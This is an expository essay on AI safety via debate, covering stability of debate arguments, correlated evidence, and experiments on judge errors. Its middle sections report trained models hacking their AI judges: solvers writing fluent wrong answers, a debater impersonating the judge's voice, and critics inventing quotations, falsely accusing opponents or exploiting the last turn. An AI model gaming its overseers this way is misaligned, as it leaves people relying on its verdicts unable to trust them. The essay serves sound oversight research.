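Bob's freedom creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has a hundred subclaims, all true, and its conclusion depends on all of them. A dishonest Bob gives each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is almost right, so Alice has no large mistake to point to, but together they put the chance that all hundred hold at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions barely move when the probabilities of the subclaims change a little. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses the letters ε and ρ in the condition. With δ and λ in their place, it requires that if no subclaim's probability changes by as much as δ, then

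change in the conclusion's probability < λδ

The main theorem sets λ at one half, which allows a shift of about one point in every subclaim to move the conclusion by at most about half a point. In the example, the conclusion moves by 63 points.

The paper compares stability to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where reviewers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion survives. To achieve stability, the paper adapts John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. Alice supports each subclaim with several separate pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. If five independent pieces are each right 99% of the time, their majority fails about once in 100,000 votes. A conclusion that needs a hundred such majorities still holds with 99.9% probability, so Bob's small doubts no longer add up to much.

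Theorem 8.3 in the first version of the paper proves that this works in general if there is enough independent evidence. The amount needed is large, because the construction repeats the vote at every layer of the argument, each time over fresh copies of everything below. With κ votes per layer and d layers, every original claim needs κᵈ pieces of evidence, so five votes in each of four layers require 625. The pieces must also be strongly independent, meaning that each remains very likely to be right even when others have turned out to be wrong.

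Nothing in the protocol checks that the evidence is independent. The paper warns that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", so no amount of questioning the judge can establish it. The paper also notes that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument whether or not the argument is stable. Instability alone therefore only reduces usefulness, because some correct arguments will fail. But once designers use voting to make arguments stable, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

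In the caffeine review, Alice cites five studies which find that caffeine helps students learn, but all five lost their weakest students before the exam. A judge who looks at each study separately and doesn't notice the dropouts approves all five, so the vote is unanimous. Leaving out any one study doesn't change the result, so the review passes its sensitivity analysis. The judge would have voted the same way on five sound studies, so the votes don't reveal the shared flaw.

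### A shared blind spot

An unreviewed forum note from 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, quantifies this weakness. In its example, all of Alice's evidence for a claim rests on one hidden assumption, which fails with probability a. If the assumption fails, every piece of evidence is wrong, and otherwise every piece is right. Each piece has an error rate of a, the same as an honest piece. But the majority is also wrong with probability a, however many pieces she supplies, whereas with independent pieces that probability would shrink exponentially.

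In the argument with a hundred subclaims, if the five pieces of evidence for each subclaim fail together 1% of the time, the chance that the conclusion holds drops back to 37%, assuming each subclaim has its own blind spot. A single blind spot shared by all hundred subclaims would do less damage, because they would all fail on the same 1% of occasions and the conclusion would hold the other 99% of the time. Correlated errors defeat the purpose of redundant evidence, but they can raise the chance that every claim in a chain holds.

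The note also asks how bad things can get if all a tester knows is the error rate a of each piece and the correlation ρ between errors. The answer follows from the variance formula. A single right-or-wrong vote has variance a(1 − a), so the share of n pieces that are wrong has mean a and variance

V = a(1 − a)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For a below one half, the majority can fail only if that share exceeds its mean by at least t = ½ − a. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often this happens. Write D for the difference between the share and its mean. For any positive c, whenever D is at least t, (D + c)² is at least (t + c)². The average of (D + c)² is V + c², so D can reach t with a probability of at most (V + c²)/(t + c)². Choosing c = V/t makes this as small as possible and gives

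P(majority fails) ≤ V / (V + t²)

For a very large number of pieces, V tends to ρa(1 − a), and the bound becomes

P(majority fails) ≤ ρa(1 − a) / [ρa(1 − a) + (½ − a)²]

If each piece of evidence is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between errors is 0.1, the majority could still be wrong 15% of the time, even with unlimited evidence.

This part of the note is correct, but its further claim that the total blind spot is the worst case is wrong. The majority fails only when at least half the pieces are wrong. Since on average only a share a of them are wrong, the majority fails with probability at most 2a, whatever the correlation. For large n, Cantelli's bound is the best possible only while ρ is at most (½ − a)/(1 − a), where it reaches 2a. Above that value of ρ, it is too pessimistic. With a = 0.2 and ρ = 1, it allows a failure rate of 64%, although the total blind spot produces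 only 20%.

The worst case is a partial blind spot, which can make voting harmful, whereas a total blind spot only makes it useless. Suppose that on just under 40% of claims, each piece of evidence is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, independently of the others, and that on the remaining claims the evidence is always right. Each piece is then wrong about 20% of the time overall, and the correlation is about 0.375. With enough pieces, the majority is wrong on nearly all of the affected claims, so it fails almost twice as often as a single piece of evidence would.

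*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* suggests estimating the correlation ρ from past debates with the same prover and refusing to rely on a vote when the bound is too high. It notes that a patient adversary could build up a good record first. Even without an adversary, ρ would be hard to estimate. If each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time, two pieces are both wrong once in 10,000 cases if they are independent, and about twice if their correlation is 0.01. A tester would need something like 100,000 pairs with known answers to tell these apart reliably. Even a correlation that small limits any amount of evidence to the value of 100 independent pieces, though for evidence this accurate the bound on failure would still be only 0.04%.

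### Combining correlated evidence

The same difficulty arises whenever someone combines many findings into one judgement, even if they assess each finding correctly. Suppose a developer is 10% confident that a new AI system is safe, then receives ten research reports. Each report's result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 6,561 to 1, a confidence above 99.9%. If all ten restate a single result, the odds rise only to 3 to 9, a confidence of 25%. Checking each report individually, however carefully, doesn't reveal which case applies.

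Real collections of evidence fall between these extremes, and it is often hard to tell where. Reports may come from copies of one model, rely on one experimental method or pass through reviewers with the same training. A shared assumption that nobody has thought to question is harder to see than a shared method. Comparing the reports two at a time is also not enough, because errors can be uncorrelated in every pair and still occur together in larger groups. If 100 pieces of evidence are each wrong 20% of the time and the errors in every pair are uncorrelated, the chance that a majority are wrong is only guaranteed to be below about 1.7%. With full independence, that chance would be practically zero.

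Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express such links, because he can say how likely the second study is to be flawed if the first is. To cover every pattern of dependence among q subclaims, he needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers, which is 1,024 for ten subclaims and over a million for twenty. In the proof, the size of Bob's computation grows with the square of that number, so the protocol has to keep the number of subclaims at each step small. Bob is also still predicting the judge, so he has no reason to report a flaw that the judge would overlook in all five caffeine studies.

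## How debaters find and exploit a predictable error

A debater can exploit a judge's blind spot without knowing that it exists. Training makes winning arguments more common, including those that win because of the blind spot.

### From verdicts to habits

In a typical training step, a debater writes several arguments on the same question, the judge rules on each, and the training algorithm makes the winners more likely. In a simple model of this process, each step multiplies the odds that the debater uses a trick instead of an ordinary argument by

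e^(ηg)

where g is the trick's win rate minus the ordinary argument's, and η is the step size. Suppose one argument in 1,000 uses the trick, which wins 90% of the time, while ordinary arguments win 50% of the time. With η = 1, the odds grow by about half at each step. After 18 steps the debater uses the trick more often than not, and after 30 steps almost always.

Random errors don't have this effect. If the judge reverses verdicts at random with probability q, an argument that would win with probability v before a faultless judge wins with probability

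q + (1 − 2q)v

With q = 0.2, a 40-point difference between two arguments shrinks to 24 points. Training slows down, but the better argument still earns more. A systematic error can make the worse argument consistently earn more.

### Two dishonest routes to a win

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that juries could reduce this risk. Either debater can exploit such errors.

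Suppose Alice again argues that the bank should freeze every flagged account. If she divides her claim into counts of honest and fraudulent transactions, she loses, because the judge handles counts correctly. So she argues instead that the detector catches 90% of frauds, which is true, and that 90% of flagged transactions are therefore fraudulent, which is false. A judge who neglects the base rate accepts both leaves, so after enough training Alice rarely uses the counts.

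Bob can exploit the same error against an honest Alice. She states that about 9% of flagged transactions are fraudulent, and he objects that this is absurdly low for a detector that catches 90% of frauds. If the debate ends there, the judge sides with Bob. If the rules let Alice break her claim down into counts, she can still save it, so a limit on the length of the debate may decide who wins.

A dishonest Alice still has the harder task, but she can improve her chances by choosing how to divide her claim. If the judge errs independently on 1% of leaves, an argument with one false leaf succeeds 1% of the time. But if Alice can choose among 100 ways of dividing the claim, each with its own false leaf, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each division needs two false leaves and the judge has to accept both, that probability falls to about 1%.

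### A thousand leaves

If an honest argument has 1,000 leaf questions and the judge has a 1% chance of systematically misjudging each, a debate that follows a random path ends at a misjudged leaf 1% of the time. But such an argument contains ten misjudged leaves on average, and only about one in 23,000 contains none (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). A dishonest critic who knows where these leaves are and can choose the path therefore raises the judge's error rate from 1% to nearly 100%.

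The critic has to find the error. With ten misjudged leaves among 1,000, a critic who tried them in random order would need about 91 attempts on average to find one. That search takes little effort on a single question, but it helps with the next question only if the errors have something in common. The pattern can be rough. If 50 of the leaves concern conditional probabilities, and these include five of the ten that the judge gets wrong, a critic who picks one of the 50 at random succeeds 10% of the time, ten times as often as one who picks from the whole tree.

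The error must also be reachable under the rules of the debate. A critic who decides which subclaim to contest at every level can reach any leaf. Suppose instead that the debaters take turns choosing between two branches at each of ten levels, and that each leaf has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged. An honest opponent who knows where the errors are can then almost always avoid them. But sharing control also protects a dishonest proponent. An honest critic needs to follow a false claim down to its flaw, and the proponent can use its turns to lead the debate elsewhere.

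Finally, the error must change the result of the debate. When one leaf settles the debate, any wrong answer to that leaf does this. If the conclusion rests on several independent studies and would survive the loss of any one, the attacker needs the judge to get enough of them wrong to change the result.

### The questions that debaters choose

A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge is given. The natural distribution is the mix of questions people ordinarily ask, and the induced distribution is the mix that trained debaters put before the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of everyday questions, and the questions it gets wrong are all about conditional probabilities. If debaters learn to end 60% of their debates on those questions, the judge will be wrong in 60% of debates.

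A low error rate on natural questions is reassuring only if the debaters don't depart too far from them. If no question is more than r times as common in debates as in ordinary life, an error bound of ε on the natural distribution guarantees an error rate of at most

rε

in debates. With ε at 1%, the guarantee is already empty when r is 100. Debaters may also ask questions that people virtually never meet, and then r has no useful limit.

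Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the leaves. To measure the error rate, they also need the correct answers to those leaves, and further training can change the distribution again. Any protocol that tolerates a small share of errors therefore has to specify the distribution on which that share is measured.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured a shift of this kind in a simpler setting with no opponent. Wang trained small language models to solve school arithmetic problems, with rewards based on a second, frozen model's judgment of whether each answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the reference answer. Before training, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. The table gives the results for the smallest solver, which has half a billion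 parameters and initially got 33% of unseen problems right.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Solver's accuracy on unseen problems at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
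| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judges never changed, so they accepted more wrong answers only because the solver had learned to write different ones. Many of these wrong answers were fluent solutions with one small mistake. In one case, a larger solver worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

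Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger solver, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points on unseen problems, but the smallest showed no detectable gain. The smallest solver's failure to improve under a judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge was at fault. The training recipe is much less likely to explain why that solver collapsed under the weakest judges.

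Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance, and hacking came sooner in the one where the judge had the larger advantage over the solver. In that pairing, the smallest solver fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger solver fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge in the other. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled. But the pairings share solvers and judges, and 12 are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its advantage over the solver.

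Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern without any training, by generating several candidate answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Zhou also points out that the gap is at most 1 minus the solver's accuracy, because a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. A solver that is right 95% of the time therefore leaves at most five percentage points to exploit.

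### What an honest opponent can change

Wang's solvers had no opponents. In a debate, Bob can point to the sum and object that 5, 8 and 28 make 41. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on how the judge responds to such an objection.

Let c be the chance that the judge upholds Bob's best objection when Alice's answer is false, and f the chance that the judge upholds his best objection when her answer is true. A false answer then wins with probability 1 − c and a true one with probability 1 − f. Alice does better by telling the truth exactly when

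c > f

A judge can be far from reliable and still make honesty the better strategy for Alice. If Bob talks the judge out of 60% of true answers and 80% of false ones, Alice wins 40% of the time when she is honest and 20% when she lies. Even if honesty wins more often on average, lying can win more often on one kind of question, and Alice can learn to lie only on that kind.

Honest opposition works on errors that the judge can recognise when somebody points them out. A judge who neglects the base rate may recognise his error once Bob shows him the counts. But in the caffeine review, a judge who doesn't regard the missing students as a flaw will reject Bob's objection however clearly Bob explains it.

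Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when criticism helps a judge who can see everything the debaters see. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A critic, run on the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

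In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judges' macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points. The judges also endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one of the judges in those two, gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of settling it. The experiment can't show whether the critic's accuracy or the judge's checking matters more, because the two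 always occurred together and there were only five pairings. The experiment also involved no training, so the critics had not learned what their judge would believe.

An opponent may also know the truth but be unable to convince the judge of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematical solutions, using the correct answers as labels. The critic learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading a weaker judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

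### Training debaters against a judge

In an encouraging early experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) optimised debaters for persuasiveness and found that weaker judges became more accurate (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). The debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. An honest debater in this setting can win by finding the right evidence, so greater persuasiveness may partly mean better evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Khan and colleagues also selected the debaters' arguments without training the debaters' weights, which limits how far the debaters could adapt to the judge.

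*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy on similar reading questions rose by four percentage points after the debaters trained against copies of themselves, although their reward did not use the correct answers. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain. The debaters still argued assigned answers, so the experiment measured how well the judge chose between those answers, not whether debaters would choose to be honest.

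Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that is closer to the original proposal because Alice chooses her own answer. They compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdicts alone supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the RLAIF baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge ruled, and the same model learned both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her.

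In the baseline, the reward kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell and the verdicts matched the truth less and less. She learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Averaging eight votes did not stop this.

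With Bob present, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and training on the correct answers at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The lasting accuracy probably matters more to developers than the two extra points, because on a task with no known answers they couldn't tell when the baseline had peaked and would have no obvious point at which to stop training.

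Slower learning may explain some of the contrast. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so after the same number of steps the debaters had probably had less opportunity to hack the judge. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly what caused it.

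The opponent, Bob, also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues now think that debaters will hack the judge by default unless the designers restrict the players. Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. He learned the same nitpicking style whether the prompt asked him to confirm correct solutions or to argue as strongly as he could against Alice.

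They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob now invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost up to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, but she also began writing in capital letters and making accusations against Bob.

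Kenton and colleagues found that rewards on training problems and unseen problems differed much more when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from a judge. This may be because mathematical skill is fairly specific to each problem, while a judge's weakness can be the same on all of them. If so, a debater can discover a trick on a few problems and use it on the rest, which would help explain why hacks are easy to learn.

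Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems and used a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and condemn it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. These results come from a single random seed for each protocol.

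The condition c > f explains how the solutions could improve while the judge got worse. When the critic attacks everything, f rises, but as long as the judge still rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones, the proposer gets more reward for being right, even if it loses most of its debates. This might be acceptable to a developer who only wants good solutions, but not to one who relies on the verdicts to tell whether a particular solution is sound.

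The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why hacking was worse in one of them. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the length of its reasoning. The critic also spoke last. Having both sides submit closing statements simultaneously would remove that advantage, but the critic might find another.

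### From model judges to human ones

Every experiment that trained a model against a judge used another model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, so the gap between people and far more capable AI could lead to different failures. A person would probably notice Alice speaking in the judge's voice. But a debater can hack any judge whose errors stay the same while the debater learns, and people can have such errors too.

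Human verdicts cost much more than a model's, but a company could easily buy as many as Wang's smallest solver used against the weakest Qwen judge. The solver took about 19 training steps of 64 verdicts each, or roughly 1,200 verdicts, to raise the judge's acceptance of wrong answers halfway from its initial rate to 100%. The same progress against the strongest Qwen judge would have taken about 12,000. Human judges might require far more, but in practice a model trained to predict human verdicts would supply most of the rewards. Debaters could then find the model's own flaws, which a human check might catch, and the human errors it had learned to reproduce, which a human check would miss.

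Manipulations found using model judges can also work on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers wrote manipulated debates about detective stories and tested them on six language models. They kept a debate only if the manipulation swayed at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and rewrote the rest. When 369 people then judged the debates, the manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers didn't show people the debates that failed the model test, so it is unknown how much the selection contributed to this effect. The selection was also a very light search compared with thousands of steps of training.

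AI systems are already highly persuasive without any training against a particular person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' views on British policy questions. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

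Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Word limits are therefore a plausible safeguard for human judges too, although persuading someone with more information isn't necessarily the same as exploiting a preference for length.

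The advantage was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so drawing a panel from different groups would not obviously avoid it. But the people in these conversations heard only one side, and the policy questions had no correct answer. In a debate, both sides would have the same persuasive ability. Whether that ability helps a true claim more than a false one depends on the errors that human judges make and how readily they correct them.

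## What experiments show about the errors of human judges

A judge who gets 30% of debates wrong may have a 30% chance of error on every question, or may always fail on three questions in ten and never on the others. Both judges are right 70% of the time, so an experiment in which one person judges each question once can't distinguish them.

A second answer to each question makes the difference visible. Let p be the chance of a wrong answer on a particular question, and a the average of p over all questions. If the two answers are independent once the question is fixed, then

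P(both wrong) = a² + variance of p

Suppose judges are wrong 30% of the time on average, and each question is answered twice. Both answers will be wrong 9% of the time if every question has the same chance of error, and 30% of the time if the errors always fall on the same questions. The excess over 9% measures how much one person's errors persist if he gives both answers, far enough apart that he doesn't just remember the first, or how much two people's errors overlap if each gives one. Neither measurement shows whether debaters can find the errors, which takes an experiment with debaters who search for them.

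Most of the evidence below is less direct and comes from checking whether judges' mistakes correlate with an identifiable factor, such as the judge's earlier belief, an adviser's answer or the question itself.

### Causes of wrong verdicts

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people about a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. The researchers attributed 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which they expected better debaters to avoid. With a single adviser, they attributed 52% of the errors to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, a problem they expected to get worse as advisers improved.

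Khan and colleagues also classified errors by cause, in an experiment where people got 161 of 953 judgments wrong, or about 17%. The cause of an error is only a loose guide to whether another judge would also have gone wrong in the same debate. If the honest debater misses the decisive quotation, nearly every judge will probably side with the dishonest one, even if none of them is biased, but a judge who misreads a sentence may be the only one who does.

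### Errors that follow an earlier belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues designed their questions so that a false belief would push judges towards particular wrong answers. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and exoplanets. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft should also reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

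They recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept the responses of 507. Each participant first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they started with a true or a false belief. The two groups were usually similar in size, and when they weren't, a script randomly removed people from the larger one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned in one could affect how they judged another.

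Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The percentages for each group correspond to these numbers of people:

| Condition and starting belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
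|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Adviser, true belief | 48 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Adviser, false belief | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Before the debate, 36 of the 45 judges who started with a false belief were wrong. That is 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so their errors were clearly biased in one direction. The debate corrected 13 of those 36, but 25 of the 45 ended with the wrong answer, compared with 14 of the 47 who had started with a true belief.

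The false-belief group gained more, but mainly because more of its members started with a wrong answer. Debate corrected 36% of the wrong answers in that group and 33% in the other, leaving about two-thirds of the errors in place. It rarely introduced new errors in this experiment, since 35 of the 39 people who were wrong after the debate had given the same wrong answer before it.

The judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing in a group of 92, but they weren't guessing. If they had been, about 19 of the 38 who started with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one, and only four did. The comparison with the single adviser is weaker evidence for debate, because the two groups started ten points apart and their final scores differ by only nine points, a gap that could be due to chance. The better evidence is that 19 judges changed from wrong to right while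 four changed from right to wrong.

A further 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After a debate about the 1970s flight ban, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A debate that removes a false belief should also correct other answers that depend on that belief, whereas one that only settles a single claim leaves the source of the errors in place. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the 95% confidence interval for the second, 49% to 67%, includes chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because the final score is so close to the 57.6% scored by judges who answered the debated question. But the interval for the difference between these two scores is −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to confirm or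 rule this out.

Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. One general statement they scored as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. Many specialists would probably dispute that, and a judge who rejected it may have been better informed than one who accepted it.

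Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied beliefs that people hold more strongly. They selected 68 of 650 people as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them.

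Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues also report differences of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These are easy to mistake for the gains from debate, but they compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after advice from a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

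That similarity is encouraging, but the sceptics started only two points behind in accuracy, whereas the corresponding gap in Carro and colleagues' debate group was 42 points. Rahman and colleagues tested judges with strong opposing beliefs, but those beliefs may not have mattered much for the claims being judged. Many of the claims had little to do with scepticism, such as whether men have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

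Two groups of judges can also be equally accurate but make opposite errors. Sceptics might wrongly reject claims that a vaccine works, while mainstream judges might wrongly reject claims that some kind of mask doesn't work. Both groups could be right 70% of the time, yet a debater who knew the judge's group could still choose to lie about the claims that group tends to misjudge. Sorting the errors by which belief each claim favours would test for this.

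As in the other experiment, most of the wrong final answers were ones the judges had started with. The reported percentages imply that judges were wrong at the end of 134 of the 448 debates, and had started with the same wrong answer in about 91 of these. This may be partly because judges were reluctant to change their minds within a single session, which would lead them to keep right answers as well as wrong ones.

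### Errors that follow the adviser

Recchia and colleagues distinguish two biases that could affect human judges of AI. Confirmation bias leads judges to favour information that fits what they already believe, so they may stick to a wrong answer. Automation bias leads them to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it, so they may give up a right answer because a machine disagrees.

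The single-adviser sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment allow a rough comparison of how judges responded to advisers who agreed and disagreed with them. Judges kept their initial answer in 86% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and switched in 60% when the adviser argued against it. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they gave up their answer in 71 of 140 sessions. Overall, judges ended up wrong in 63% of sessions when the adviser was wrong and in 16% when the adviser was right. Of the 179 wrong verdicts, 144 matched the answer the adviser argued for.

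These errors are systematic, and anyone who controls the adviser can predict them. But the experiment can't show whether the judges trusted the machine or found its arguments convincing, because it had no human adviser making the same arguments. Debate's advantage over the lone adviser was larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics (15.2 points against 4.7), mainly because mainstream judges had given up right answers more often with the lone adviser (61% against 39%).

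The comparison between debate and a single adviser has another weakness. Rahman and colleagues ran the adviser sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges also had more practice by the time they judged debates. Both the selection and the practice could make debate look better than a single adviser, but neither affects the comparison of judges' answers before and after a debate.

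Deference can also improve a judge's score, which makes it hard to notice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The paper suggested that cross-examining the model had helped participants. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and propose that part of the gain may have come from a simpler strategy, in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

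Suppose somebody knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time. He is then right on 82.5% of the questions:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825

A judge who follows this strategy does better than the model alone, even though he has never assessed one of its arguments. All his errors come from the model, so another judge with the same strategy and knowledge will make the same mistakes. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything he knows.

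The evidence for this strategy comes from 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the idea that cross-examination wasn't the source of their success, but they may also have talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on reading questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes for these, too little to read the whole story, so they had few answers of their own to rely on.

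Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person received four questions with two possible answers each. The model, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly (75%). People who talked to the model before answering were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had always accepted its direct answers. People who first read one argument for each side were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

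According to Recchia and colleagues' extended account, each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand, and 72 participants (37.5%) reached the right answer to that question. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from what it told them. A more capable model that consistently defended a wrong answer would give participants less help in finding the right one.

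When people read both sides, they moved less towards the model's answers and were more accurate when it was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less closely, because they trusted the model less even though it was right most of the time. A developer would probably accept this trade-off if a few undetected errors could do serious damage.

### Errors that survive research

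The participants in that experiment had about seven minutes per question and no way to check the model's claims. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much better conditions. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised the probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4.

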